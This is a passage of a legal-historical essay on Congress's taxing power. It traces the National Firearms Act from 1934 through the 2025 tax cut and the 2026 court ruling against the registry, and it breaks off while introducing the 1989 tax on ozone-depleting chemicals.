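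Congress could almost certainly enact the whole scheme now, tax included, because it can regulate futures trading directly. Taft observed in *Bailey* that the difference between a tax and a penalty may not matter when the same government can impose both. The Court's 2012 ruling that the commerce power did not support the health insurance requirement would not prevent this, since the justices objected to Congress making people enter a market, and grain traders are already in one. Congress would not need to name the right power either. In 1922 the Court refused to uphold the futures tax under a commerce power that Congress had not invoked, but in 2012 it upheld the insurance requirement as a tax even though Congress had based it on the commerce power.

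The design is more doubtful if it rests on the taxing power alone. In its favor, the charge rose with the quantity sold, ignored the seller's state of mind and went to the Treasury, and anyone willing to pay it could lawfully trade off the exchange. Its defenders could also argue that *NFIB* undercuts Taft's complaint that the conditions for exemption were irrelevant to collecting the tax. Buying health insurance does not help officials collect a tax either, yet it allowed a person to avoid the payment upheld in *NFIB*. On this view, conditions for escaping a tax may serve any lawful purpose, and only duties imposed on the people who owe it must help with collection.

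The rate is the main argument against treating the charge as a tax. Roberts relied on the fact that people could sensibly choose to pay, and no grain trader could sensibly pay ten times the usual profit on a bushel. The charge would probably have raised almost nothing, and a tax must raise at least some revenue. The act also went well beyond offering an exemption, because officials from three departments supervised the exchanges continuously and could bar individual traders from all of them. Roberts did not say when a charge becomes too punitive to be a tax, but twenty cents a bushel is probably past that point.

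A lower rate might have saved the tax. At one cent a bushel, some traders might have paid to stay off the approved exchanges, and the charge would have looked much more like the insurance payment. But it would also have put much less pressure on the exchanges to accept the Secretary's conditions.

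## The National Firearms Act, 1934 to 1986

Twelve years after the Supreme Court struck down the grain futures tax, the Justice Department asked Congress to tax another trade that it believed Congress could not ban. In the National Firearms Act of June 1934, Congress imposed a $200 tax and extensive paperwork on transfers of machine guns, silencers, and short-barreled rifles and shotguns. Inflation eventually made the tax a minor expense. The paperwork requirements remained, although Congress had to rewrite them after the government lost a case in 1968. In 1986, Congress also barred civilians from acquiring newly made machine guns.

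### Why the Attorney General asked for a tax

Attorney General Homer Cummings presented the bill to the House Ways and Means Committee in April 1934. He said that gangs escaped the local police by driving across state lines, and that at least 500,000 armed criminals were at large, twice the combined strength of the Army and Navy. He had roughly estimated that number from crime and prison records.

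Cummings told members that the federal government had no general power to deal with local crime, so the bill relied on the taxing and commerce powers. According to the hearing transcript, the House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9066* (1934), he preferred to use the taxing power to track guns from owner to owner, because the Treasury already had officials and procedures for collecting such taxes and the revenue could cover the cost. He also thought a tax would be safer in court, saying that a ban on possessing machine guns might raise a constitutional question, but a law that taxed them and punished people who had no proof of payment would not.

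One member asked why Congress should let anyone outside the government buy a machine gun. Cummings mentioned bank guards. Another member, Hatton Sumners of Texas, suggested that a revenue measure had to let the guns change hands "at least in theory," and Cummings replied, "That is the answer exactly."

He did not expect criminals to pay the tax or hand over their fingerprints. He wanted to "make it easy to convict them when they have the weapons." If officers caught a gangster with a machine gun and no papers, prosecutors could convict him without proving a robbery or a murder. A committee member noted that the government had already prosecuted one outlaw for income tax offenses because it had no other way to convict him.

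The Justice Department also gave the committee a summary of Britain's Firearms Act of 1920, a licensing law that did not have to be written as a tax. A British applicant had to satisfy the local police chief that he had a good reason for owning a gun and would not endanger the public. The certificate cost about $25, lasted three years and could be revoked. Cummings's bill had no test of need and relied on the price and on the buyer's willingness to identify himself.

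### How handguns left the bill

Cummings's draft covered pistols and revolvers, shotguns with barrels shorter than sixteen inches, any other concealable gun, silencers for these weapons, and machine guns. He suggested a transfer tax of $200 on a machine gun and $1 on everything else. Anyone who bought a pistol, or received one as a gift, would also have had to supply fingerprints and a photograph.

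Representative Fuller of Arkansas predicted "an awful revolt" among private citizens. He said Arkansas had once required people to register pistols, but the legislature repealed the law because it was so unpopular. He asked Cummings to leave pistols out and write the strongest possible law for machine guns and sawed-off shotguns. Cummings said that half measures would be a terrible mistake, but he lost the argument. Halbrook, a lawyer who has litigated against the government over the Act and wants Congress to narrow it, credits the National Rifle Association with getting handguns removed.

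The committee explained the change in a report reprinted in the Senate Finance Committee's *Taxation and Regulation of Firearms* (1934). The committee thought citizens were justified in keeping a pistol for protection, but saw "no reason why anyone except a law officer" should have a machine gun or a sawed-off shotgun.

Congress removed handguns, the easiest guns to conceal, from the bill but still taxed other concealable guns. The bill came to cover short-barreled rifles after Representative Knutson, from a deer-hunting district, suggested adding the words "or rifle" to the clause on shotguns. Halbrook says the aim was to keep hunting rifles from counting as concealable weapons. He adds that the final bill covered silencers for every kind of gun, although nobody at the House hearings claimed that criminals were using them.

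Congress fixed one weakness in the draft, which defined a machine gun as a weapon that could fire twelve or more shots without reloading. Sumners asked whether a manufacturer might make one that fired eleven. Cummings doubted it, because Colt was the only company making the kind of machine gun that gangsters used and it had been cooperative. The final definition covered guns that fire more than one shot with a single pull of the trigger, so a smaller magazine would not exempt a gun.

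### What $200 meant in 1934

The table compares the rates Cummings suggested with those Congress adopted.

| Charge | Cummings's suggestion | The 1934 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax on manufacturers and importers | $5,000 | $500 |
| Yearly tax on dealers | $200 | $200 ($300 for pawnbrokers) |
| Transfer of a machine gun | $200 | $200 |
| Transfer of any other covered weapon | $1 | $200 |

The House had set the yearly tax on manufacturers and importers at $1,000, and the Senate halved it. Congress raised the transfer tax on sawed-off shotguns from the $1 Cummings had suggested to $200.

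A machine gun then cost about $200 delivered, so Cummings called the charge "about a 100-percent tax." Halbrook cites a federal figure of $1,524 for the average family's annual income in this period. The tax alone equaled nearly seven weeks of that income, and the gun and the tax together equaled more than a quarter of a year's. The tax was a larger share of the price on cheaper weapons. Joseph Adams, a Miami hotel manager, was the defendant in perhaps the first prosecution under the Act. He had passed an unregistered automatic rifle to a friend, who tried to sell it for $150, less than the tax on that sale would have been.

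Cummings expected his proposed charges to raise about $100,000 a year. The only yield on record from the first years is from the $200 yearly tax on dealers, which 27 paid in 1934 and 22 in 1935, for totals of $5,400 and $4,400. Few businesses, then, wanted to sell these weapons openly under the new rules.

The tax may not have been the only cause of that. Colt had already promised the Justice Department, in what Cummings called a gentleman's agreement, to be far more careful about who received its machine guns. Because gangsters' machine guns came mostly from one manufacturer, that promise could have cut the supply without any tax.

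### The Supreme Court upholds the dealer tax

A federal court in Illinois convicted a dealer named Sonzinsky of selling covered firearms without paying the yearly tax. He argued that the tax was really a penalty, meant to suppress a trade that only the states could regulate. In March 1937 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Sonzinsky v. United States*.

Justice Stone wrote that "every tax is in some measure regulatory," because it hinders the taxed activity compared with untaxed ones. The Court would not look for hidden motives behind a tax that Congress had the power to impose. Stone distinguished the dealer tax from the child labor tax, which the Court had treated as a way of enforcing a code of conduct. The only rule attached to the dealer tax was registration, which plainly helped officials collect it. The tax also raised some revenue, as payments from a few dozen dealers showed.

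The ruling did not address the transfer tax or the rules for identifying buyers, because an appeals court had already set aside Sonzinsky's other conviction. The tax and identification rules were the more burdensome part of the scheme and harder to justify under the 1922 reasoning, because fingerprints and photographs do more than help collect money. Even so, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas notes that the taxing power supported these requirements for nearly ninety years.

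The Act also survived a Second Amendment challenge. In *United States v. Miller* (1939), the Court reinstated charges against two men accused of carrying an unregistered short-barreled shotgun across state lines. The Court had no evidence that such a gun had any use in a militia, but the defendants' lawyer had neither filed a brief nor attended the argument.

### A registry that asked people to confess

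Under the 1934 Act, a buyer filled in a government order form and attached his fingerprints and photograph. The seller paid the tax by buying a stamp and sticking it on the form, wrote in the gun's serial number, and sent a copy to the Commissioner of Internal Revenue. The buyer kept the stamped original. When he sold the gun, he had to pass on the stamped orders from every earlier sale, so the papers served as a chain of title. Manufacturers, importers and dealers who had paid the yearly tax could trade with one another without the forms, but had to report those trades.

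The 1934 committee report does not mention any official approving a sale in advance. By the 1960s, Treasury regulations required advance approval and a certificate from the local police chief, or another acceptable official, that the buyer meant to use the gun lawfully. A police chief who refused to sign could make a purchase difficult. Much of what made the tax resemble a license therefore came from the Treasury's rules.

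The original system also did not cover people who made weapons for themselves, since someone could buy an ordinary shotgun and cut down the barrel without selling or transferring anything. The Senate Finance Committee's *Machine Guns and Short Barreled Firearms* (1952) recommended a bill to tax the making of such weapons and to let the government seize any made without payment. By the time of the next major Supreme Court case, the law taxed making as well as transfer.

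The more serious defect concerned guns that people already owned. At the 1934 hearing, Cummings said he feared that requiring current owners to register would be unconstitutional, although he did not explain why. Congress required it anyway and gave owners sixty days to register. It later made registration a continuing duty for anyone holding a covered gun, except people who had made or acquired it in compliance with the Act. In 1958 it made possessing an unregistered firearm a separate crime.

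As a result, nearly everyone who had to register had already broken the law. The form recorded the owner's name, address, employer and Social Security number, where he kept the gun, and whether he had ever been convicted of a felony. Federal officials could pass his answers on to the state police.

Haynes, a Texas defendant, pleaded guilty to possessing an unregistered firearm but pressed his constitutional objection on appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Haynes v. United States* (1968), on the same day it decided the gambling cases that limited compelled registration. Justice Harlan wrote that the registration duty was aimed mainly at people who had obtained a gun without following the Act's other rules, and that registering would make them much more likely to be prosecuted.

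The government argued that Haynes's crime was accepting a gun that no earlier owner had registered, so the law was not punishing him for failing to report himself. The Court found that the wording did not support this reading. The government also pointed out that an innocent person might find a lost gun and have to register it. The Court agreed that such cases existed, so it did not strike down the registration rules, but it held that anyone who properly claimed the Fifth Amendment privilege had a complete defense. Chief Justice Warren dissented.

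The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which now administers the Act, writes in its short history, *National Firearms Act*, that the ruling left the law "virtually unenforceable." That is a little strong, since the Court had not touched the taxes and said Congress could still regulate and tax firearms. But possession of an unregistered gun was the charge that best fitted Cummings's plan, because prosecutors had to prove only that the defendant had the gun and that it was not registered. The people most likely to face that charge now had a defense.

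### How Congress repaired the registry

Congress rewrote the Act later in 1968. People who already hold unregistered guns no longer have to register them, but they also cannot make the guns lawful by doing so. Manufacturers, importers and makers now register the weapons they produce or bring in, and each seller registers the gun to the next buyer.

Congress also barred prosecutors from using information in an application or registration as evidence of crimes the filer had already committed or was committing at the time. It broadened the definition of a machine gun and added a category of "destructive devices," which includes grenades. It also wrote into the statute a requirement that officials approve each sale.

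The steps for a transfer have stayed much the same since:

1. The seller files an application, known today as Form 4, describing the gun in detail, including its serial number, and identifying the buyer.
2. The buyer supplies fingerprints, a photograph and personal details. He also sends a copy to the chief local law enforcement officer, who can warn ATF of anything that would disqualify him. Before this notice, the buyer had needed an official's certificate, which gave local police more influence.
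3. The seller pays any tax due and receives a stamp as proof of payment.
4. ATF checks the application. By law it must refuse if the sale, or the buyer's possession of the gun, would be illegal.
5. Only after approval, which can take weeks, may the seller hand over the gun.
6. The gun is then recorded under the buyer's name in the National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record, a central registry of these weapons.

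Owners must keep proof of registration and show it on request. A violation can bring ten years in prison, a $10,000 fine and loss of the gun. A conviction can also mean a lifetime ban on owning any firearm.

The new design came before the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Freed* (1971). Prosecutors had charged several people with possessing unregistered hand grenades. The defendants said registering would incriminate them in California, where possessing grenades was a crime under state law. The Court upheld the law without dissent.

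Justice Douglas reasoned that the seller makes the statements about the gun, and that the buyer's fingerprints and photograph help make his possession lawful. The 1968 law barred officials from using the records against the buyer for past or present crimes, and the government told the Court that in practice it did not share them with other law enforcement agencies. The defendants also argued that the records might help convict them of future crimes. Douglas answered that the Fifth Amendment does not protect people against the consequences of "a career of crime about to be launched."

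The repair worked because the law no longer required people outside the system to identify themselves, which is also why the Harrison Act's order forms survived in 1969. But the registry became much less useful for finding people who already held illegal guns. It remained a record of lawful owners that officers could check against any weapon they found, much as Cummings had wanted.

The Court strengthened that comparison by holding that prosecutors must prove a defendant knew he had grenades, but not that he knew they were unregistered. Douglas thought nobody would be surprised to learn that "possession of hand grenades is not an innocent act."

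### Closing the machine gun registry

In the Firearm Owners' Protection Act of 1986, Congress banned civilians from possessing or transferring machine guns, except those lawfully possessed before May 19 of that year. Government agencies could still buy new ones, and owners could transfer older registered guns with an approved application and payment of the $200 tax.

The 1986 ban on new machine guns for civilians worked like a quota that allowed no new production. The number that civilians lawfully owned could only fall, as weapons broke, disappeared or passed to the government. Buyers competed for what was left, and prices rose. Registered machine guns now commonly sell for well over $10,000.

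Even by that cautious figure, a machine gun costs more than twice what it did in 1934 after adjusting for inflation, when $200 was worth about $5,000 in today's money. The tax stayed at $200. In 1934 that equaled the price of the gun, so a buyer paid $400 and half went to the Treasury. On a $10,000 gun the tax is 2 percent, and the seller keeps almost all the extra value that scarcity created.

Congress could have written the tax as a percentage of the price. The federal government already taxed handguns at 10 percent in 1934, and a percentage tax rises with the price without new legislation. A machine gun tax at the 100 percent rate Cummings described would now raise $10,000 on a $10,000 sale. But Congress designed the 1986 limit to restrict possession, not to raise money, and it left the old tax unchanged.

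The first dispute over the new limit was whether it applied to all civilians. Congress had exempted possession "under the authority of" the United States, and a federal judge in Georgia thought this might include anyone whose machine gun ATF had agreed to register. An appeals court in 1990 rejected that reading, under which civilians could have kept registering new guns and the ban would have had little effect.

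A second problem came from combining a ban with a law based on a tax. After 1986, ATF stopped accepting the $200 tax on new civilian machine guns. In 1991, a federal court in Illinois dismissed charges against a defendant, reasoning that if the government refused to collect the tax, it could not use the taxing power to punish people for failing to register the gun. The federal appeals court in Denver reached the same conclusion in 1992, but another appeals court later rejected the Illinois ruling. The Justice Department responded by telling prosecutors to use the 1986 ban instead when the tax and registration rules were impossible to obey.

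Defendants then argued that the ban was unconstitutional because Congress had not tied possession of a machine gun to interstate trade. The appeals courts upheld it under the commerce power, not the taxing power that had supported the registry. The judges of one court split eight to eight.

### How inflation wore down the tax

The Northern District of Texas estimated that the $200 tax of 1934 equals $5,000 in today's dollars, close to Halbrook's figure of $4,741. By the court's estimate, prices have risen about 25-fold, so $200 today is worth what $8 was in 1934, and the tax has lost about 96 percent of its real value. That works out to average inflation of about 3.6 percent a year over nine decades.

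To preserve the tax's original burden, Congress would have had to raise it 25-fold or link it to a price index. Congress did neither, and a tax once large enough to discourage almost any buyer became a modest addition to the cost of many weapons.

The 1986 limit on machine guns created a much higher price barrier than the tax originally had. But civilians could still buy newly made silencers and short-barreled rifles, so as the tax lost value, the main obstacles left were the application, the checks and the wait. Halbrook writes that registered owners now use both widely, partly because the $200 tax is "no longer what it used to be." He argues that this use brings them under the Second Amendment, which the Supreme Court has held protects weapons in common use. If he is right about the tax, letting it erode helped create the ownership that opponents of the remaining rules now cite. In 2025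 Congress cut the tax on these weapons to zero.

### What the crime evidence can show

The best-known figure on crime comes from Stephen Higgins, then ATF's director, who testified to the Congress that passed the 1986 law. He said that about 118,000 machine guns were registered and that there had been fewer than ten cases of one being used in a crime or violent incident, which is less than one case per 10,000 guns.

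The closing of the machine gun registry cannot explain that record, which built up before the cutoff. The tax is also a doubtful explanation, because consumer prices in 1986 were about eight times their 1934 level and a buyer paid only about $25 in 1934 money. But the tax was far heavier for earlier buyers, and the figure does not show when the guns were sold.

The background checks and the police certificate are more plausible explanations for the low crime among registered owners. They let officials turn away people with criminal records, and each buyer knew the government had his fingerprints and his gun's serial number. But applicants also selected themselves. A person planning a robbery has good reason to avoid a process that requires a photograph and a wait, and can look for an illegal gun instead. Cummings had predicted this in 1934, so he would have expected low crime among registered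 owners even if the Act had done nothing to disarm gangsters.

For that reason, both supporters and opponents of the Act can use Higgins's figure. Supporters can say it shows that careful screening works. Halbrook uses the rarity of crime with registered short-barreled rifles and silencers to argue that Congress should remove them from the Act. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with similar owners who did not go through the process, which the figure does not include. It also leaves out crimes committed with unregistered machine guns, so it cannot show whether the Act reduced machine gun crime overall.

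The count also depends on the registry's accuracy. If a gun's record is missing or has the wrong serial number, officers who recover the gun at a crime scene will probably class it as unregistered, and the crime will not count against registered owners. Because fewer than ten cases are known, a few such mistakes would change the rate considerably, though it would probably still be low.

Errors matter even more to the owners. If 1 percent of the records were wrong, about 1,180 of the 118,000 guns would have bad records. Since 1968 an owner has had no way to register a gun he already holds, so he cannot file again if his record is lost. His protection is the proof of registration that the law requires him to keep. If he has lost that too, or inherited the gun without it, he may be unable to show that it was ever lawful.

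## What happened when Congress cut the firearms tax to zero

On July 4, 2025, President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that cut the tax on making or transferring most weapons covered by the National Firearms Act to zero. Congress kept the requirements to apply, submit fingerprints, wait for approval and register the weapon. Thirteen months later, a federal judge in Texas held that the registration rules were invalid without the tax, and in October 2026 the government stopped enforcing them almost everywhere.

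### A zero rate beside a working registry

The new rates took effect on January 1, 2026.

| Taxed item | Until the end of 2025 | From January 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns | $200 to make or transfer | $0 |
| "Any other weapons," such as guns disguised as pens or canes | $200 to make, $5 to transfer | $0 |
| Machine guns and destructive devices | $200 to make or transfer | $200 |
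| Yearly tax on manufacturers and importers | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Yearly tax on dealers | $500 | $500 |

Gun-rights supporters had wanted to remove silencers and short-barreled guns from the Act altogether, but the Senate's rules prevented it. Republicans passed the law through reconciliation, a procedure for budget bills that needs only a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that does not change federal spending or revenue, or changes them only as a side effect of some other policy. Cutting a tax plainly changes revenue, but the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, concluded that ending a registration requirement, which is a change in gun policy, did not qualify. AmmoLand's *ATF Drops CLEO Notification from Form 1 NFA Applications*, an article on a gun-rights site,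 blamed Republicans for letting "an unelected bureaucrat" block the plan.

Applications appear to have risen after the tax fell to zero. The Smoking Gun's *Trump's ATF Boasts of Wins After Shift in Priorities*, published by the gun-control group Everytown, quotes ATF as saying it had already processed more forms under the Act in 2026 than in all of 2025. That fits a $200 price cut, but it does not show how much demand grew, because ATF counted forms processed rather than forms received and had also sped up its processing. Some buyers probably also delayed applying in late 2025 to avoid the tax.

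The tax was still raising substantial revenue when Congress cut it to zero. ATF recorded 2,195,034 transfers of covered weapons in 2025. Many of those transfers were untaxed because registered dealers could trade with one another tax-free, but if even a quarter had been taxed at $200, the tax would have raised about $110 million.

### Home stills and a tax that raises nothing

On the day Trump signed the law, a group including the Silencer Shop Foundation (a Texas nonprofit), Gun Owners of America and several manufacturers sued ATF. Fifteen states joined them, and the court later added a nearly identical second case. Judge James Wesley Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas decided both on August 5, 2026, in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF*.

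The challengers argued that Congress had based the registry on its taxing power, and that the Supreme Court had upheld the Act in 1937 because registration helped collect a tax. They said the rules for silencers had no constitutional basis once there was no tax on silencers to collect.

Hendrix agreed. The Constitution lets Congress "lay and collect Taxes" to pay debts and provide for defense and the general welfare, and he reasoned that a charge that raises no money cannot serve those purposes. He also relied on the Supreme Court's statement in the 2012 health insurance case that the "essential feature of any tax" is that it produces at least some revenue.

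This rule has less Supreme Court support than that phrase suggests, because the payment in the 2012 case did raise money. Congress later cut that payment to zero, and in 2019 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the taxing power therefore no longer supported the insurance requirement. The Supreme Court reversed in 2021 because the challengers had no right to sue, and it did not decide the tax question. Two dissenting justices, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the Fifth Circuit on that question.

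The firearms tax is a clearer case of a tax that raises no revenue than the match tax of 1912, which raised almost nothing only because factories stopped making the taxed matches. From January 2026, the tax on silencers was zero, so it raised nothing no matter how many people bought them.

Hendrix also relied on *McNutt v. DOJ*, a Fifth Circuit decision from earlier in 2026 about making liquor at home. Federal law taxes spirits and has banned distilling in a dwelling since 1868, even for people willing to pay the tax. A hobbyists' association and several people who wanted to distill at home challenged the ban. The usual defense of such a rule is that a home still is easy to hide from tax collectors.

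The Fifth Circuit held that the ban exceeded the taxing power, mainly because it raised no revenue. Someone who obeys the ban makes no spirits and so owes no tax. In the court's view, the taxing power lets Congress require people to pay money into the Treasury and "no more."

The government could still argue that the ban helped Congress use its taxing power, since the Constitution lets Congress pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out its other powers. The Fifth Circuit read both words strictly. In its view, a supporting rule is necessary only if it is "plainly adapted" to the power it serves, not just rationally linked to it. The rule is proper only if its connection to that power is plain, because otherwise Congress could take over the states' police power.

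This test is stricter than the one the Supreme Court applied to the narcotics tax in 1919, which required only "some reasonable relation" to taxation. Hendrix cited both tests. The choice between them mattered because the government could still point to one firearms tax.

### Could the dealers' yearly tax support the registry?

Congress had kept the yearly tax on firearms businesses, and the government argued that registration still helped collect it. An ATF employee said in sworn statements that a person who keeps applying to transfer silencers may be running a business and owe the dealer tax, and one who keeps applying to make them may owe the manufacturer tax. In 2025 ATF rejected 691 applications because of problems with the yearly tax, including failure to pay it.

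Hendrix calculated that even if all 691 rejections involved an unpaid tax, they would be 0.03 percent of the year's roughly 2.2 million transfers. He also cited government production figures showing that, between 2016 and 2020, businesses that already paid the yearly tax made 87.5 percent of silencers, 88 percent of short-barreled rifles and 98.5 percent of short-barreled shotguns. He argued from these figures that the rules could help find unpaid yearly taxes in at most about 12 percent of cases.

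The rejection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a check that every applicant must pass can keep people honest while turning away very few of them. The very low rate of reported violations among registered narcotics dealers looked like a success for the same reason. The sums involved support Hendrix more strongly. If all 691 rejections had exposed a missing payment, the government would have recovered between about $345,000 and $691,000. To find that money, it was fingerprinting private buyers who would never owe the tax.

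He also made a structural argument. Congress put the registration duty for firearms businesses in its own section of the Act, which nobody challenged, and ATF can already use that section to identify who should be paying. Businesses that pay the yearly tax are also largely exempt from the making and transfer taxes, so Congress seems to have designed separate systems for two groups of people.

The government claimed that the registry supported criminal enforcement of the yearly tax. But a 1968 provision bars the use of registration information to prosecute a registrant for past or current crimes, so Hendrix held that the government could not now defend the registry as a source of evidence for prosecuting tax evaders.

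He worried most about where the government's theory would lead. Borrowing an example from the challengers, he wrote that if Congress charged grocers a dollar a year, it could require anyone who wanted broccoli to submit an application and fingerprints in case they were secretly a grocer. The example is extreme, but the government had no clear answer to it. Almost any rule about a product can help identify someone who sells it without paying a business tax.

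### The case for the commerce power

The government's better argument rested on the commerce power, which does not require a tax and reaches much further now than it did in 1934. The businesses that make most covered weapons sell them in a national market. The production figures that weakened the government's case on the yearly tax would help it here, because they show that the industry is largely commercial.

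The government's lawyers also argued that Congress does not need to name the power it is using. The Supreme Court wrote in 1948 that a law's validity "does not depend on recitals" of the power behind it. The lawyers pointed to the Act's definition of "transfer," which includes selling and leasing. They also argued that because the challengers were attacking the rules as a whole, they had to show that no application of them was valid. The commerce power easily covers a silencer that a manufacturer ships from Utah to Texas, so on this view the challenge should have failed.

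The government had precedent in the same circuit. In *United States v. Ardoin* (1994), the Fifth Circuit held that prosecutors could still use the Act against unregistered machine guns after the 1986 ban. The court wrote that the Act could rest on the "preserved, but unused, power to tax" or on the commerce power.

Three local governments (Baltimore; Columbus, Ohio; and Harris County, Texas) and three gun-control groups (Brady, Everytown and Giffords) entered the case as friends of the court. The groups argue more broadly that the registry keeps especially dangerous and easily hidden weapons away from criminals. In a joint comment on a later ATF proposal, they quoted the Justice Department's 2025 description of the Act as a response to armed crime, "a major national problem" (Everytown, 2026). That history supports federal regulation better than it supports a tax, because a national crime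 problem is a reason to use the commerce power but does not show that registration raises money.

Hendrix answered that the issue was which power Congress had used, not which power it could have used. He found only taxation in the disputed rules:

- They sit in the Internal Revenue Code, next to the taxes they supported, in parts with headings such as "Tax on Transferring Firearms."
- They do not mention interstate commerce and apply equally to a gift between neighbors.
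- Two other provisions of the Act, on moving unregistered guns across state lines and on illegal imports, do mention interstate or foreign trade, so Congress knew how to invoke that power when it wanted to.
- Congress wrote the Federal Firearms Act of 1938 and the Gun Control Act of 1968 around interstate trade, and kept them apart from the tax law.

He treated the commerce passage in *Ardoin* as a side remark because the judges had already upheld the Act as a tax. He also thought that it conflicted with earlier Fifth Circuit decisions and that the Supreme Court had since narrowed the commerce power. He quoted Judge Wiener, who argued in a partial dissent in the same case that judges may not uphold a law under a power Congress did not choose.

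An appeals court would have been most likely to question this part of the ruling. The Fifth Circuit generally treats a second, independent reason for a decision as binding, and *Ardoin* can be read as giving two. The 2012 health insurance case is also awkward for Hendrix, because the Supreme Court upheld as a tax a requirement that Congress had based on the commerce power. Hendrix said that case was different because the text and structure of the insurance law made a tax reading fairly possible, while nothing in the firearms rules pointed to commerce.

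The history of the Act offers support to both sides. Hendrix noted that a commerce-based gun law would almost certainly have failed in 1934. But Congress rewrote the Act in 1968, when courts read the commerce power very broadly, in the same statute that created the commerce-based Gun Control Act. Attorney General Cummings also told the House in 1934 that his bill drew on both the taxing and commerce powers. Hendrix declined to consider what was said at the hearings, because only the enacted text is law.

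In 2025 Congress left the registry's rules in force with no tax to support them, after the Republican majority had tried to remove them and failed because of the Byrd rule. A defender of the registry could argue that Congress presumably did not mean to leave rules with no effect, but their survival is weak evidence of what most members wanted.

### Who the ruling covered

The challengers asked for an order protecting everyone in the country. Hendrix refused, because the Supreme Court had held in 2025 that federal judges probably lack the authority to protect people outside the case. His injunction covered the plaintiffs, the members of the plaintiff associations, and the agencies and local governments of the fifteen states. It also covered customers of the plaintiff businesses and of the associations' member businesses, but only in their dealings with those businesses. He left out the associations'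 undefined "supporters" and the relatives of people the order covered.

Because the plaintiffs had won their argument about Congress's powers, the judge did not decide whether the rules violated the Second Amendment. The order did not affect machine guns, destructive devices or the yearly tax.

Even this limited order could have a wide reach. Silencer Shop, a seller that shares its name with the lead plaintiff, told dealers in its *FAQs* (2026) that gun stores in states that allow silencers counted as "customers" if they bought their stock from the company. NSSF (2026), the gun industry's trade association, warned its members that the judge had granted relief only to the plaintiffs. A store owner reading both would have had trouble telling whether a particular sale was a federal crime.

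### No appeal and no enforcement

Hendrix delayed his order for seven days so that the Justice Department could ask a higher court to suspend it. The department let the deadline pass (Lynch, 2026, *Justice Dept. leaves in place ruling that deregulates silencers*), and the order took effect in mid-August. The department said it was still assessing the ruling's impact. In September, CBS News, citing unnamed sources, reported that the President had told the department not to appeal (*Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*, 2026).

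On October 9 Attorney General Todd Blanche announced that the Justice Department would not appeal. The sixty days allowed for an appeal after the ruling had already run out. ATF (2026) announced the same day that it would stop requiring applications, approval, registration and tax stamps for the four untaxed categories, and that the change would apply to everyone. In court, the department's lawyers had opposed extending the order even to the manufacturers' customers.

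ATF's director, Robert Cekada, told the Associated Press that questions from the public and Congress had flooded in after the ruling, and that a single national policy was fairer than a confusing patchwork. The confusion was real, but the department could have asked for a suspension of the ruling and let the Fifth Circuit settle the law for everyone in its three states. Instead, it applied a ruling it had argued against to people the judge had deliberately left out.

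*Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (ABC News, 2026, carrying an Associated Press story) describes one large exception. ATF will keep registering weapons for residents of about fifteen states because those states' laws require buyers to go through the federal process.

Machine guns and destructive devices remain under the full federal system, including the $200 tax. The Gun Control Act still applies to the untaxed weapons, so anyone buying one from a licensed dealer must fill out the standard purchase form and pass a background check. Writing for Everytown's news site, Lickenbrock (2026) points out in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA "Liberty and Justice For All"* that private sellers in many states do not have to run a background check, and that people who build their own silencers no longer need to apply first or mark them. Before October,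 federal law required ATF checks for both groups.

The head of Silencer Central, a large seller, said his company would ship silencers to 30,000 dealers so that customers could buy one and leave with it the same day. ATF had about 6.9 million silencers in its registry by then, which suggests that the application process was no longer much of a barrier for law-abiding buyers. It is too early to measure any effect on crime. Because in practice the registry mainly served to screen buyers, any effect would probably come from people who would have failed or avoided the check and can now buy privately.

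### What the ruling does not settle

Owners who skip registration take a legal risk, because the statute has not changed. In guidance quoted in Lickenbrock (2026), *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*, ATF warns that enforcement could resume if Congress passed a new tax, a court overturned the injunction or the department withdrew its policy. Unregistered weapons would then be contraband, and their owners could face felony charges. Registering late generally would not fix the problem. ATF still accepts registrations from anyone who wants that protection. The registry therefore continues on a voluntary basis for buyers outside the fifteen or so states, and it will increasingly cover only the most cautious of them.

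The ruling binds the government only in its treatment of the people it covers. It comes from one trial court and no appeals court has reviewed it, so judges elsewhere are free to disagree. *McNutt* carries more weight because it is an appeals court decision that trial judges in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi must follow. Hendrix cited similar challenges then pending in federal courts in Missouri and Kentucky as a further reason not to issue a national order. The new policy may leave those courts with little to decide, because the government has stopped doing what the challengers object to. The question could still come up in a criminal case if prosecutors charge someone over an unregistered silencer bought after the tax ended.

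Congress could restore the registry fairly easily if it had the votes. It could re-enact the rules under the commerce power, with a finding about interstate trade like the one that saved grain futures regulation in 1922. It could also bring back a tax, and on Hendrix's reasoning about revenue even a small one might be enough, as one dollar a year was for the Harrison Act's order forms in 1919. *McNutt* makes a small tax less certain to work, because a judge in those three states would have to decide whether fingerprints and a wait for approval are "plainly adapted" to collecting it.

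## The 1989 tax on ozone-depleting chemicals and how it fitted with production quotas

Congress put the firearms tax and registry in one statute, but it divided control of ozone-depleting chemicals between two agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used the Clean Air Act to limit how much each company could make or import, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) taxed the chemicals by the pound from January 1990. The two systems were independent except for one rule on exports.

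### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and car air conditioners, expanded plastic foam and cleaned circuit boards. Halons, a related group of chemicals, put out fires in aircraft and military vehicles. Both are very stable near the ground, but high in the atmosphere ultraviolet light breaks them apart, and the fragments destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from that light.

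On September 16, 1987, the United States and 23 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. They agreed to hold their production and consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut both to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. They also agreed to freeze three halons at the 1986 level in about 1992. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

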